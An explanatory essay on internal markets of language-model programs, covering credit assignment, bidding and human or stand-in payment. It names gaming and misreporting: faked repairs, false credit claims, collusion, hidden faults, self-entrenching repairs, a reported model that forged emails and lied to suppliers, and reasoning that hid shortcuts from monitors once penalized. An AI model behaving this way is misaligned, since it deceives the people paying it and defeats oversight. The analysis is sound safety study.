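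If the repair fails, the coder ends with −10 credits. It could bid 60 with only 50 in its account because the published pseudocode, unlike the Hayek machine, doesn't limit bids to a program's wealth. The market removes the coder, resets the other programs to 50 credits and runs the task again, so another coder may win the turn. The replays continue until no program goes bankrupt or the market reaches a set number of attempts.

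In Holland's system, programs could profit from newcomers that went bankrupt. The reset makes this harder because the searcher has to return the 60 credits that the bankrupt coder paid. But a coder with 200 credits could fail three times before going bankrupt on the fourth, and the searcher would keep the 180 credits from the first three sales. Replaying also requires a task that can be restarted. If the coder deleted the wrong files on the user's server, resetting the credits wouldn't restore the files.

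For each program that goes bankrupt, the market may add an altered copy of the richest program or an amended version of the failed one. It also adds a batch of new programs at regular intervals, some based on the richest program and some on the poorest. If the population falls below a minimum, the market adds altered copies of the original programs.

A prompt generator writes the new program's instructions. In one experiment, a program called the Evaluator kept requesting a resource-intensive test of changes that made no difference to the score. The generator instructed the Evaluator's successor to run lighter checks first and to request the test only if they suggested a real chance of improvement.

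In the Hayek machine, as Baum and Durdanovic describe it, a program could have a child only when its wealth exceeded ten times the standard starting sum. The parent paid the child's starting money and typically received a tenth of the child's profits. In *Economy of Minds*, the pseudocode doesn't charge the parent, so a rich program loses nothing if its copies fail. Any starting money for newcomers is therefore new money, which breaks credit conservation. Breaking conservation ended cooperation in the Hayek machine, and the reset prevents only part of the problem.

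Baum and Durdanovic also tried a version of the market in which some programs only created other programs and earned a share of their profits. After a week, this version performed 30 to 50 per cent better than a control that replaced the programs they created with random variations. But the creators took so much computing time that the machine did no better than its simpler version. The prompt generator in *Economy of Minds* holds no money, so it neither profits from good newcomers nor pays for bad ones.

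### The newcomer's bid

A newcomer with a low bid might never win a turn, and rent would then remove it before anyone knew whether it was useful. *Economy of Minds* prevents this by setting the newcomer's bid just above that of its strongest eligible rival:

newcomer's bid = highest rival bid + *ε*

where *ε* is a small random amount. If the best existing coder bids 60 credits, a new coder might bid 61. It wins the first auction for which it is eligible, and its bid never changes afterwards. Baum's first paper on the Hayek machine, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), described a stricter market, in which newcomers could enter only if they had a greater expected value than their direct competitors.

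Each newcomer raises the highest bid a little, so bids can rise above the true value of a turn. If a coder succeeds in 70 per cent of repairs, making its turn worth 70 credits, newcomers of equal skill might enter at 61, 62 and so on until one enters at 71. That newcomer loses an average of one credit per turn, so it should eventually go bankrupt.

Luck can hide such small differences for a long time. More starting money protects good newcomers from bad luck, but it also lets bad ones stay longer. A coder that bids 61 makes an average profit of nine credits, but if it starts with 50 credits, it has a 30 per cent chance of going bankrupt on its first turn. If it starts with 500, its chance of ever going bankrupt is at most about 2 per cent, ignoring rent. The same 500 credits would keep the overpriced coder in business for about 500 turns on average.

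A proof in the paper's appendix shows that selection corrects overbidding in the long run. Among programs that keep winning in a recurring state without ever going bankrupt, the highest bid ends up between the best program's average income for that state and that income minus the largest possible *ε*. Programs that bid more than they earn eventually run out of money. If the surviving bids are too low, a good newcomer will eventually enter, make a profit and survive.

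The proof assumes that a good newcomer always has some chance of appearing and that each program's average income stays the same. But a program's income includes the next winner's bid, which changes whenever a newcomer takes over the next step. The proof also doesn't establish how long the correction takes, and the experiments trained on only 30 to 100 tasks, so at any given moment the winning bid may well be above the true value.

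Another result in the appendix shows that if every bid is within *β* credits of the true value in every situation, the market loses at most 2*β* credits per step compared with an ideal coordinator that always picks the best program. Fixed bids make this a weak guarantee. Suppose a turn is worth 80 credits to the coder when the searcher's diagnosis is clear and 20 when it is muddled. Any single bid is at least 30 credits wrong in one of these cases, so the guarantee allows a loss of 60 credits per step. The coder need not wake up for a muddled diagnosis, but if it does, the searcher earns the same for bad notes as for good ones.

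Newcomers can also disrupt a system that works. When Kwee and colleagues let the five programs of the published Blocks World solution have children, progress slowed sharply, probably because the children always won their first auctions. Baum and Durdanovic also saw newcomers cause frequent failures, so they measured the machine's skill only on problems during which no newcomer entered.

*Economy of Minds* similarly freezes the population before each test, with no payments, rent or births. The test scores therefore leave out any drop in performance from trying new programs. This is reasonable for measuring what the market has learned, but a software assistant that kept learning while in use would expose its user to some of the new programs' failures.

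### Results on five tasks

The researchers limited each program, for example to one tool, one role or a short answer. They wanted to know whether a market of such programs could match a complete agent, meaning one language model that does the whole task with every tool. The comparisons also include GEA, in which complete agents improve by sharing experience.

| Task and measure | Market, average | Market, best | Comparison |
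|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, accuracy | 43.9% | 57.0% | Complete agent 51.9% |
| Financial research, accuracy | 52.5% | 65.0% | ReAct 45%, GEA 50%, agents that debate 50% |
| Scientific research, accuracy | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best |
| Chip design, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | not reported | ReAct 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
| Data transfer, cost in dollars (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | OpenEvolve 930 |

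The mathematics problems came from MATH, a collection with five levels of difficulty. A planner, an executor and a verifier could write only 64 to 256 tokens per turn. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the market's accuracy rose from 15.9 per cent to a best result of 57.0 per cent after training on 100 problems. The best result was above the complete agent's 51.9 per cent, but the average, 43.9 per cent, was below it. The complete agent's score is a published figure and was not measured in the same experiment. With Gemma-2-9B, also a small model, the market's accuracy rose from 4.2 to 45.1 per cent, against 44.3 for the complete agent.

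Training on problems ordered from easy to hard gave about 57 per cent accuracy, compared with about 47 per cent for the reverse order. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 10 to 20 per cent, which suggests that some of what the programs learned on easier problems carried over.

For financial research, each program had one of four tools, such as a search of company filings. In the main run, accuracy rose from 45 to 60 per cent over 30 training tasks. The test had only 20 questions, so the rise was from 9 correct answers to 12. A system with a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would score below 40 or above 60 per cent about a quarter of the time. The result is encouraging, but it isn't firm evidence that the market beats GEA and the debating agents, which scored 50 per cent.

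The scientific research test also had 20 questions, which were much harder. The best result, 20 per cent, is four correct answers, compared with one for GEA. The averages cover versions from throughout training, and even the market's is less than two correct answers.

In the chip-design task, programs searched for ways to run each of 24 parts of a neural network on a chip with as little energy and delay as possible. The market's designs scored about 9 per cent better than those ReAct produced with the same model, and were about twice as good as those from DOSA, an optimisation method that doesn't use language models. The market's design was 37.5 times better than DOSA's for one part of the network, but DOSA's was about 2.5 times better for another.

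The market repeatedly produced an efficient layout that chip designers already knew, though the researchers hadn't put it in the instructions or rewarded it directly. The language model may have seen the layout in its training data, so the market may have helped bring out existing knowledge.

The data-transfer task, Cloudcast, gave the strongest result. The programs edited code that plans how to copy data between cloud data centres, starting from a version whose transfers cost $1,035 in a simulation. *Economy of Minds* reports on its project page that the market reduced this to an average of $673 over three attempts. OpenEvolve, a single coding agent that repeatedly improves a program, reached $930. A group of programs without market selection reached only $999 in the best of 30 attempts, so repeated tries alone don't explain the gain.

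### What happens without parts of the market

The researchers also changed the market's settings on MATH and removed parts of it on the finance task.

| Version | Average accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, original settings | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| MATH, ten times the rent | 41.8% | 47.0% |
| MATH, a fifth of the reward | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| MATH, four times the reward | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Finance, full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
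| Finance, no auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Finance, no new versions of failed programs | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Finance, no copies of rich programs | 33.5% | 60.0% |

Raising the rent tenfold lowered the average score on MATH by only two points, so the rent doesn't seem to need precise tuning. The size of the reward mattered a little more. If it is too small, useful programs may be unable to cover their rent, and if it is too large, one lucky success can support a poor program for a long time.

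On the finance task, removing the auctions lowered the average score by only 4.5 percentage points, or less than one question out of 20. Removing either source of new programs lowered it by at least 19 points, to below the 45 per cent at which the full market had started. In this test, new instructions contributed far more than auctions did. It would be useful to test the same programs with a central controller that chose which ones act and which are copied, with no money involved.

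People still set the market's rules. The pseudocode has 13 settings, including the rent, the step limit and the probabilities of the different ways new programs are created. John reports that Chloe Huangyuan Su, one of the researchers, hopes future programs will propose better rules.

### Turns cost money, but tokens don't

*Economy of Minds* sells only the turn to act. It doesn't divide processor time, memory or tokens, and a program's use of them never affects its wealth. A coding program that writes 20,000 tokens pays the same bid and rent as one that writes 200. By contrast, the Hayek machine and Google DeepMind's market charged programs for the computing they used.

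The wake-up checks may use more tokens than the work itself. One scientific research task took ten turns with 14 programs in the market. If every program checked before every turn, the 140 checks would use 700,000 tokens at 5,000 tokens each. A program pays nothing for a check, so it has no financial reason to read less of the task. Its instructions can also grow without any charge, even though the model rereads them at every check.

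Reading is the main expense for agents more generally. Smith (2026), in *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, describes a study which found that agents' coding tasks used about 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code, and that most of the cost came from what the agents read. Fan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Communication*, argue that free communication between language models is wasteful because it ignores scarcity, and they use an auction to limit it.

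Free tokens also make the results harder to compare. On Cloudcast, the market ran for 30 episodes and OpenEvolve for 300 iterations, but an episode can include many turns. The ten episodes whose steps the paper lists took 107 turns in total. At that rate, 30 episodes would take about 320 turns, plus the wake-up checks. Counting tokens would be fairer, since some programs only read a file and a turn may therefore be smaller than an OpenEvolve iteration. John says the researchers plan to compare the market with other methods using equal amounts of computation.

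The market could subtract the cost of each program's tokens from its wealth. Suppose 1,000 tokens cost one credit, and a verifier reads 5,000 tokens in each of 20 checks before winning one turn. The checks alone would cost it 100 credits, so it would need to earn more than that from the turn to make a profit. This would favor programs whose wake-up conditions are accurate and take few tokens to check.

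### Rich families and lost variety

Because the market copies its richest program, one successful family can come to dominate. In a training run of 40 scientific research tasks, descendants of a single executor accounted for nine of the eleven successes. Over five generations, the executor's instructions grew from four points to eight. The additions included parts of the verifier's job, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the answer back into the original equations.

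The work often became shorter as a result. An early success took ten turns and used all five roles, while a later one, on purifying proteins, took three turns and didn't use a verifier. The researchers traced these changes through the instructions but didn't test whether any particular line caused a success.

Shorter chains save computing power but can bankrupt the verifier. If the executor's own checks are good enough for most tasks, the verifier earns little and still pays rent. If it went bankrupt, the market would have no independent check on the tasks the executor gets wrong. The verifier didn't go bankrupt in this run, and a task near the end still took ten turns, with the verifier acting twice.

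Variety is also important for finding new solutions. On the finance task, the market did worst when it copied rich programs but didn't create new versions of failed ones. Kwee and colleagues' machine settled too early on a reliable route through the maze, keeping it even though one of the programs involved wrote to memory when a better design wouldn't have needed to.

Copying the richest program can help raise prices that are too low. A program can grow rich because it has no rival and buys its turns cheaply, which leaves the programs that act before it underpaid. If its altered copy becomes active in the same situations, the copy bids slightly more for the same turn, so the seller earns more. But if each copy adds about one credit, raising a bid from 5 to 40 would take about 35 copies.

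To test whether a generalist would take over, the researchers also added a program with all four finance tools to a market of programs with one tool each. The generalist multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks, then fell back to a single copy, while two specialist families grew to between five and eight members. The researchers think this happened because the generalist's instructions became long and cautious, while each specialist's became more precise about the mistakes it tended to make.

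This is only one experiment with 30 tasks. All the programs used the same language model, so the generalist had more tools but no more ability. A generalist with a much stronger model might well take over, especially in a market that doesn't charge for the extra computing.

Groups of programs can also dominate. According to the paper's appendix, payments within a group cancel out, so bankruptcy depends on what the group earns from outside. If that income covers its costs, the group can survive or even form a monopoly. For example, a coder could buy the task for 60 credits and sell it to a tester that only collects the user's 100 credits. Together they gain 40 credits before rent, whatever the tester pays the coder.

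## How a person's judgement becomes payment

The programs in *Economy of Minds* earned money or went bankrupt based on scores a computer could calculate. In the chip-design task, for example, the market paid only when a new design beat the previous record. A smaller experiment, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), paid programs for answering arithmetic questions and fined them for mistakes. So far, experiments in which programs learn from their earnings have based payments on automatic scores like these. Pearson wanted a person to make the payments, but no published experiment seems to have tried this. The case for human payers therefore rests on theory and on markets in which language models were the judges.

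### Five ways to steer a market

| Way of steering | What the person must know | How often she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for finished work | What the result is worth to her | After each task, or each one she checks |
| Setting a price or budget beforehand | What success is worth, and how to detect it automatically | Once for each kind of task |
| Choosing between suppliers | Which offer she prefers at the stated prices | Whenever she wants to reconsider |
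| Training a stand-in judge | How to judge a set of examples | Often at first, then for occasional checks |
| Changing the market's rules | How a rule affects the whole market | Rarely |

Paying for finished work requires the least foresight from the person. The user of the software assistant reads the sales report and pays 100 credits if she likes it, so she can reward a quality that she couldn't have described beforehand. But she has to decide how much the work is worth, which is easy when a repair either works or fails and harder when a report is correct but badly laid out. She could copy the chip-design rule and pay only when a result beats the last one, so that she only has to compare the two. Payments would then become rarer as the results improved, though the programs would still owe rent.

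A person who sets the terms beforehand doesn't have to judge each result, provided that success can be recognised automatically. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, 20 copies of one language model, each with different instructions, received 100 units of currency for every answer and lost 500 for every wrong one. A copy therefore had to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even, before any other costs. The person setting such a fine only has to decide how many right answers make up for a wrong one.

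*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a study of a simulated freelance marketplace, uses two kinds of contract. With full payment, a program that wins a job with a bid of 60 credits receives 60, whatever the quality of its work. With performance-adjusted payment, it receives its bid multiplied by its performance score, so a score of 70 per cent earns 42 credits. Full payment needs no judge, but a program loses nothing by doing bad work until clients, who choose on price and reputation, stop hiring it.

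A price can also come from the cost of the work. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built a market in which 25 language-model agents hire one another. They set the reward for each unit of work at

5 × reference cost ÷ success rate

where the reference cost is what a standard model spends on tokens in one attempt. If an attempt at the repair costs two credits and 40 per cent of attempts succeed, the reward is 25 credits. When no agent bids for a task, the market raises the reward until one accepts. No one has to say what the repair is worth, which is convenient but also the weakness of the method. A pointless job that usually fails would earn more than an easy one that the user badly needs.

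Miller and Drexler expected users to shape agoric systems mainly as consumers. If one program writes a sales report for three credits and another writes a better one for five, the user can decide whether the better report is worth two more credits without knowing how either program works. In *Markets and Computation*, users also pay for each use of a program, so they can switch without wasting the price of a licence.

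This works only if the user can compare the suppliers. Miller and Drexler suggested reputation services that buy from programs anonymously and sell what they learn. A new program without a reputation could post a cash bond, which it would lose if it did poor work, but a trusted third party would still have to judge the work. A reputation service also needs many customers to cover its costs, so in a system with one user, she would have to pay for it herself.

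Consumers can also make standing offers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) suggest replacing the reward function with people who bid on the outcomes they want, which could help when their wishes differ. For example, an accountant might offer 60 credits for a correct sales report, and a sales manager 50 for one that arrives before eight. A program that delivers a correct report before eight earns 110. But if both people want the same thing, each may wait for the other to pay.

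The rules need changing least often, but the effects of changing them are the hardest to predict. Liu and colleagues compared several versions of their market, running each one ten times, usually for 24 rounds. When agents could see their trading partners' model families, trade between families fell sharply, and neither the quality of the work nor the agents' wealth improved as expected. The normal market replaced one agent every six rounds. Replacing three agents every three rounds reduced both quality and wealth. Telling the agents to be honest didn't consistently reduce underpayment. These results come from one group of 25 agents and may not hold elsewhere, but they give a user good reason to try a new rule on a copy of her market first.

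### Bids between payments

In the bucket brigade, later programs' bids pass the user's payment back to earlier programs, often in advance. When the coder buys the searcher's diagnosis for 60 credits, its bid is a forecast that the repair will bring in at least 60 on average. The searcher gets the credits at once, even if the user doesn't look at the repair until Monday.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a market in which language models each add a piece of reasoning to a shared message. Human feedback sets the final reward, and all earlier payments come from bids. The person has to judge only the answer, and the models' forecasts determine how credit is divided among the steps.

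*Economy of Minds* proves a limit on losses when bids are accurate, and this limit holds even if the payer rewards only the final outcome. But the proof assumes that the market already chooses well, so it doesn't show that the market would learn to do so from occasional payments.

Programs can also base their bids on each other's forecasts. If the tester will pay 80 credits for the coder's change, the coder can profitably pay 70 for the diagnosis, even if the user would never pay that much for the repair. Nothing corrects these prices until the user pays or fails to pay. *Economy of Minds* compared bids fixed when a program enters the market with bids written by language models, a single bid shared by all programs, and Holland's bids in proportion to wealth. The fixed bids worked best, which the paper considers consistent with Baum's finding that adaptive bids can produce speculative bubbles.

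### Judging one task in twenty

A busy user might check only one repair in 20, picked at random after the work is finished. To keep the programs' average income the same, she pays 2,000 credits instead of 100 for each good repair she checks. A coder whose repairs always work still earns an average of 100 credits per task, so if it bids 60, its average profit is still 40.

Its risk is very different. If the coder starts with 1,200 credits, it can afford only 20 tasks before it needs a payment. The chance that the user checks none of them is

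0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so this perfect coder has a 36 per cent chance of going bankrupt before its first payment. Later gaps between payments raise its chance of ever going bankrupt to about a half. If she paid 100 credits for every repair, it would never lose money.

Rare payments also help bad programs survive. Suppose another coder succeeds only half the time. It earns an average of 50 credits per turn, so if it bids 60 it loses an average of ten credits per task. It still has a 40 per cent chance of receiving 2,000 credits within its first 20 tasks, which would pay for 33 more turns. A market that copies its richest program would often copy whichever one the user happened to check.

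Several changes would lower the perfect coder's risk:

| Change | Chance of bankruptcy before the first payment | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | Nothing |
| Lend the coder 2,400 credits | 5% | A useless coder can lose 3,600 credits instead of 1,200 |
| Lower its bid from 60 to 20 | 5% | The searcher receives 20 credits for a task it bought for 25 |
| Check one task in five and pay 500 | 1% | The user judges four times as often |
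| Let ten such coders pool their money | almost 0% | A useless member lives off the others |

A loan is hard to price because the lender can't yet tell a good coder from a useless one. If a useless coder borrows 2,400 credits and spends them on turns, the money ends up with the searcher, and the lender has paid for work that helped no one. Each extra credit also helps less than the one before. *Economy of Minds* proves that a profitable program's chance of ever going bankrupt falls exponentially with its starting wealth. In this example, each extra 1,200 credits roughly halves the chance, from a half to a quarter and then to an eighth.

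Lower bids remove the need for a lender, but they pass the shortage of money to programs earlier in the chain. The searcher would lose five credits on every job and eventually go bankrupt, even though its work is good. A coder that cuts its bid may also lose its turns to a rival with larger savings, so the market would favour wealth over skill.

The user can also judge work in batches. In Diagon, each contract covers ten units of similar work, because the agents' deliberation would cost too much if they traded one unit at a time. A user could likewise read ten short reports together and give them a single mark. This saves her time when the reports are alike, but one mark can't show which report was wrong.

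### Stand-in judges

A stand-in judge is a model that sets payments in the person's place. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models, already uses one. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. In an internal market, the person could judge a set of examples at the start, and a reward model trained on those judgements could then set the programs' payments after every task.

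Diagon gives some idea of how well language models set payments. An agent that hired another inspected the finished work without seeing its benchmark score, then paid between half and all of the agreed price. The agents easily recognised excellent work and obvious failures, but for work that scored above zero and below 0.5, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16. Of the work that scored at least 0.5, 14 per cent earned less than 95 per cent of the agreed price.

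Guaranteeing half the price limited the damage, since adequate work must have earned at least 89 per cent of its price on average, but it also meant that failures earned half price. These agents paid out of their own balances, so they gained by paying less. A stand-in that spends the user's money wouldn't have that motive and might judge more fairly.

A person's occasional checks can correct a stand-in's mistakes. Suppose the stand-in pays its own estimate of each result's value, and the user still checks one task in 20. On a task that she checks, the program also receives

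20 × (the user's value − the stand-in's estimate)

Suppose a good repair is worth 100 credits to the person, the stand-in estimates 90, and she checks one task in twenty. The coder receives 90 credits for every good repair and another 200 when she checks, which averages to the 100 she would have paid. If the stand-in estimates only 50, a coder that spends 60 credits per repair loses ten on each task between checks. With 1,200 credits it could cover those losses for 120 tasks, and the chance of waiting that long for a check is 0.2 per cent.

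Correcting an overpayment is harder. If the stand-in pays 90 credits for a useless repair and the user checks it, the coder owes 1,800 credits, which it may not have. The market could hold back part of every payment until the next check, but then good programs would have to wait for their money again. The stand-in also has to read every result. At one credit per 1,000 tokens, reading 5,000 tokens adds five credits to the cost of each repair. Programs can also earn more by learning what the stand-in overvalues.

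### Paying a model for information

In RLHF, the model may know more than the person who rates its answers, so she may reward an answer that she would reject if she knew what it left out. In a proposal called reinforcement learning from market feedback, the rater instead has a problem to solve and can buy information from the model. The model's earnings serve as its reward in training, so it learns to supply information that is worth buying.

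Information is hard to sell, because a buyer can't value it without seeing it and has no reason to pay once she has seen it. In the Information Bazaar, an earlier design, a language model reads the offers on the buyer's behalf and decides which to buy. She sees only what it bought, and the system can then delete its memory of the rest.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses a numerical example to show that missing context remains a problem even with inspection. Adapted to the assistant, the example has a user who wants the probability that the server's disk will fail this week and starts with an estimate of 10 per cent. The searcher has information that the disk logged errors last night, which would raise her estimate to 40 per cent. It also has information that someone has since replaced a faulty cable, which would then lower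 her estimate to 20 per cent.

Suppose she values a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gives to what happens, at 100 credits per unit. If she pays according to how much the information seems to have improved her forecast, the searcher earns 31 credits for reporting the errors alone, but only four for reporting both the errors and the cable. The searcher therefore earns more by not reporting the cable, although the errors alone leave her with a worse forecast than she would have had with no information.

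Part of their answer is to let the inspecting model buy information too. Before it buys the report of disk errors, it can search the market for evidence against the report. It must also remember what it learns. In their example, a person choosing between rice and legumes learns that raw legumes are toxic and then, while checking that claim, that boiling removes the toxins. If she forgets the second fact, she chooses rice, although boiled legumes would be healthier. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, for an ideal reasoner, remembering everything bought along the way does at least as well on average as any other procedure in which each decision uses only information the buyer has paid for.

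They consider this market unsuitable for training, where the model has to use resources to generate information. Instead, they propose letting copies of the model speak in turn. Each copy can add information or correct an earlier copy, and the process ends when no copy expects to gain by adding more. The rater waits until then to work out what each contribution was worth, using everything she has learned.

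In the disk example, if one copy reports the errors and the next reports the cable, the first loses five credits and the second earns nine. The first copy would have earned four by reporting both facts itself. More generally, in equilibrium the first copy reports enough that no later copy can profit by adding to it, and the others stay silent. The number of copies must not be fixed in advance, because a fixed group could agree on statements that raise its total pay.

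This protection fails when the truth is expensive to defend. Suppose the disk is failing, a cheap but misleading log entry suggests that it is fine, and only a test costing 100 credits can settle the question. Each copy expects that if it reported the failure, another would produce the log entry and none would pay for the test, so no copy reports it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the harm can't exceed the cost of defending the truth, but they haven't done so yet. They built a working server for trading information but reported no training run. Their calculations also assume a rater who updates her beliefs perfectly, which a person reading a long exchange of corrections may struggle to do.

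The rater judges later than in RLHF and with more information. She has to read more for each judgement, so the method suits occasional checks, or teaching a stand-in judge, better than paying after every task.

### Complete feedback

With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person can score what a model produces but can't correct how it reached the answer. Suppose one program tries to keep a user's sales reports working, and another does whatever will persuade her to pay. As long as both give her the same reports, they earn the same scores, however many times she scores them.

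Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, uses the term *complete feedback* for a system in which the trainer can make any change she wants. His example is a market whose traders bet on whether statements are true. The trainer can add any trader, including one that cancels out another trader's bets, so she can counter an unwanted way of thinking before it affects the results.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue in their 2025 paper that when part of any market system could work better, someone can add a trader that changes it. The trader will profit if the change helps and the incentives are right. They call this an informal claim that still needs formal results. A change in their market lasts only if it is profitable, whereas Demski's trainer can impose a change because she wants it.

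Suppose the coder in an internal market sometimes deletes log files instead of repairing the sales report, and the user adds a program that buys those turns and does nothing with them. The new program has to outbid the coder every time, say with 61 credits against 60, and it never earns anything, so the user must keep giving it credits. The 61 credits go to whichever program sold the turn, which gives that program an incentive to produce more such turns.

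The market can also change only what it sells. In *Economy of Minds*, programs buy turns, but none can buy a change to the rent, the prompt generator or the language model they all share. The user would have to change those directly. The user could also prevent the log files from being deleted by taking away the coder's capability to delete them.

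## How programs can earn money without serving the person

An internal market keeps the programs that earn more than they spend. A program can make a profit by repairing the sales report, but also by faking the repair, passing off another program's work as its own, agreeing prices with a rival or making itself hard to replace. It doesn't need to want money or plan any of this, because the market will also copy a program that profits by accident from a careless habit.

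Scoring a model by money can encourage it to cheat, as the test Vending-Bench 2 shows. A language model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and its final bank balance determines its rank. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came third. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026) that the model had forged confirmation emails, lied to suppliers and refused refunds for faulty goods. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that a refund would lower its balance and therefore its score. One model running one business isn't an internal market, but a program in such a market also depends on its balance to survive.

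### Work that only looks good

The user pays according to what she notices, so a program can earn credits by faking a repair. Suppose an honest coder repairs the report in seven attempts out of ten and spends ten credits on tokens each time. If a working repair earns 100 credits, the turn is worth 60 credits on average to this coder. A faker puts today's date on yesterday's report, which costs two credits. If the user notices the fake one time in ten, the turn is worth 88 credits on average to the faker, so it outbids the honest coder.

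An honest repair earns a program more than a fake one only if the person catches more than 38 per cent of the fakes. A program that judges reports better than she does could keep her catch rate far below that, because it can predict which errors she will miss.

A judge who also reads the programs' notes may catch more fakes at first, but the programs can stop mentioning their fakes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 per cent. If those signs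 track real shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

This was the ordinary training of one model, in a small run that Google didn't use for any product. No programs bid or paid each other, so we can't use the figures to predict how fast notes would change in a market. But the same pressure applies there. Suppose two coders take the same shortcut and only one mentions it. If the judge withholds payment from the coder that mentioned it, that coder goes bankrupt and the other stays in the market.

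### False claims to credit

In a market for turns, a false claim to credit earns a program credits only if it misleads the next buyer. Suppose the coder has learned that a task with a confirmed diagnosis is worth 80 credits and one without is worth 30. If the planner writes "cause confirmed" above a guess, it can sell the guess for 80.

The coder loses money on the guesses and lowers its bids. If half of the "confirmed" tasks are guesses, the average one is worth 55 credits, so the searcher's real diagnoses also sell for 55. The searcher buys each task for 30, so it now earns 25 credits before search costs, instead of 50. If a search costs 35 credits, the searcher stops searching, and only the guesses remain.

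Programs can more easily make false claims about who contributed what when someone divides the reward afterwards. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes passing credit back from the agent that answered the user to the agents that helped it. But the user deals only with the agent that answered her, and that agent could understate how much the others did. In Pearson's design, where programs choose whom to pay, a program could also understate the help it received.

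In a debate on an AI alignment forum, one side blamed self-interest for much of the difficulty of credit assignment. In most economic models, inefficiency arises because participants want different things and each gains by claiming more credit than it deserves. The other side replied that start-ups of about 20 people with a common goal still struggle to work out who contributed what. Prices can also help people who trust each other. Early in the pandemic, one shared house replaced hours of weekly negotiation with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

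Programs with one owner need not have separate interests. An internal market gives them separate incomes to produce prices, and those incomes make exaggeration profitable. Suppose the indexer holds some memory that is worth 25 credits to it and 30 to the tester. If the indexer prices it at 35 to try to earn more, the tester won't buy it, and the system loses five credits of value.

### Collusion

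*Economy of Minds* leaves bids fixed, but programs that choose their bids could agree to keep prices low. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) calls collusion among language-model agents a recurring concern in research on such markets. Suppose two coders each value a diagnosed task at 60 credits. If they take turns being the only bidder and bid five credits, the searcher receives five instead of nearly 60.

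The auction rule affects how long such a deal lasts. Under the first-price rule, the coder that should stay out can bid six and gain 54 credits, so each has a reason to cheat the other. Under the second-price rule, the coder whose turn it is can bid its full 60 and still pay nothing. Its partner would have to bid more than 60 to take the task, and would lose money. The second-price rule, which encourages honest bids from separate programs, therefore also makes a deal between them more stable. The searcher could limit the damage by refusing to sell for less than, say, 40 credits.

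Programs can also work against the user without any agreement among them. Suppose the tester pays 95 credits for the coder's change and collects 100 if the user accepts it. If the tester finds a fault after buying the change, it earns five credits by not reporting it and loses 95 by reporting it, because the user would then reject the change. The user could pay the tester a separate fee for checking and have another program make the final sale, so that the tester's income no longer depends on approval.

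### Programs that protect their own place

Demski has described how part of a system can gain influence by causing the events it predicts. His example is a Bayesian predictor, which combines many hypotheses and gives each a weight. After every event,

new weight = old weight × (probability the hypothesis gave the event) / (probability the whole system gave it)

Suppose the hypotheses can also write messages in a log that people read. Two hypotheses start with weights of 50 per cent each. On an ordinary day, both give a probability of 80 per cent to what happens, so their weights don't change. Then one of them prints a stock tip, and people act on it. The hypothesis that wrote the tip had given that outcome a probability of 90 per cent and the other had given it 10 per cent, so the whole system gave it 50 per cent. The writer's weight rises to 90 per cent, although the system predicted worse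 than usual. A message that made the world easier to predict would have helped both hypotheses equally, so the writer's weight would not have changed.

Some readers objected that a hypothesis that can write messages is really a player, and that letting it write them is a design mistake. Demski replied that the problem can also arise without a log, whenever people's decisions depend on the predictions. The objection is weaker for an internal market, because its programs have to act on the world to be useful.

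A coder could gain in a similar way from repairs that fail again after a week. Suppose the user pays 100 credits for each repair. The coder already knows where the fault is and can fix it for two credits, while a rival would spend 40 finding it and so can bid at most 60 for the task. The coder buys the task for about 61 credits and keeps about 37 every week. Over a year, the user pays 5,200 credits for a fault that a lasting repair would have fixed for 100.

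### What conserved money and payment records can catch

Credit conservation stops programs from creating money and limits the user's losses in credits to what she pays in. It doesn't stop the faker, the planner with its false label, the colluding coders or the coder with the weekly fault, because they all receive money that someone else has paid. Conservation also holds in Demski's example, where the weights always add up to 100 per cent. Nor does it limit damage outside the market, such as deleted files.

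Payments also leave a record that a person can read. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a town of 100 language-model agents with a fixed amount of money and checked each agent's wealth against its payment history. This check can catch forged balances and missing money, but it can't show whether a diagnosis was worth the 60 credits paid for it.

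The user can still ask useful questions about patterns in the record without understanding the code. She could ask why the same report fails every week, why two coders never bid against each other or why a tester has never rejected a change. But a program that judges better than she does could avoid the patterns she looks for, for example by varying the fault and its timing.

The record is also more useful if payments don't depend on what the programs write in it. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes a passage of Google's safety report in which the company says it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. A user could likewise read the record to find out what went wrong but base payments on whether the figures in the report are correct.

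### Rivals that expose bad work

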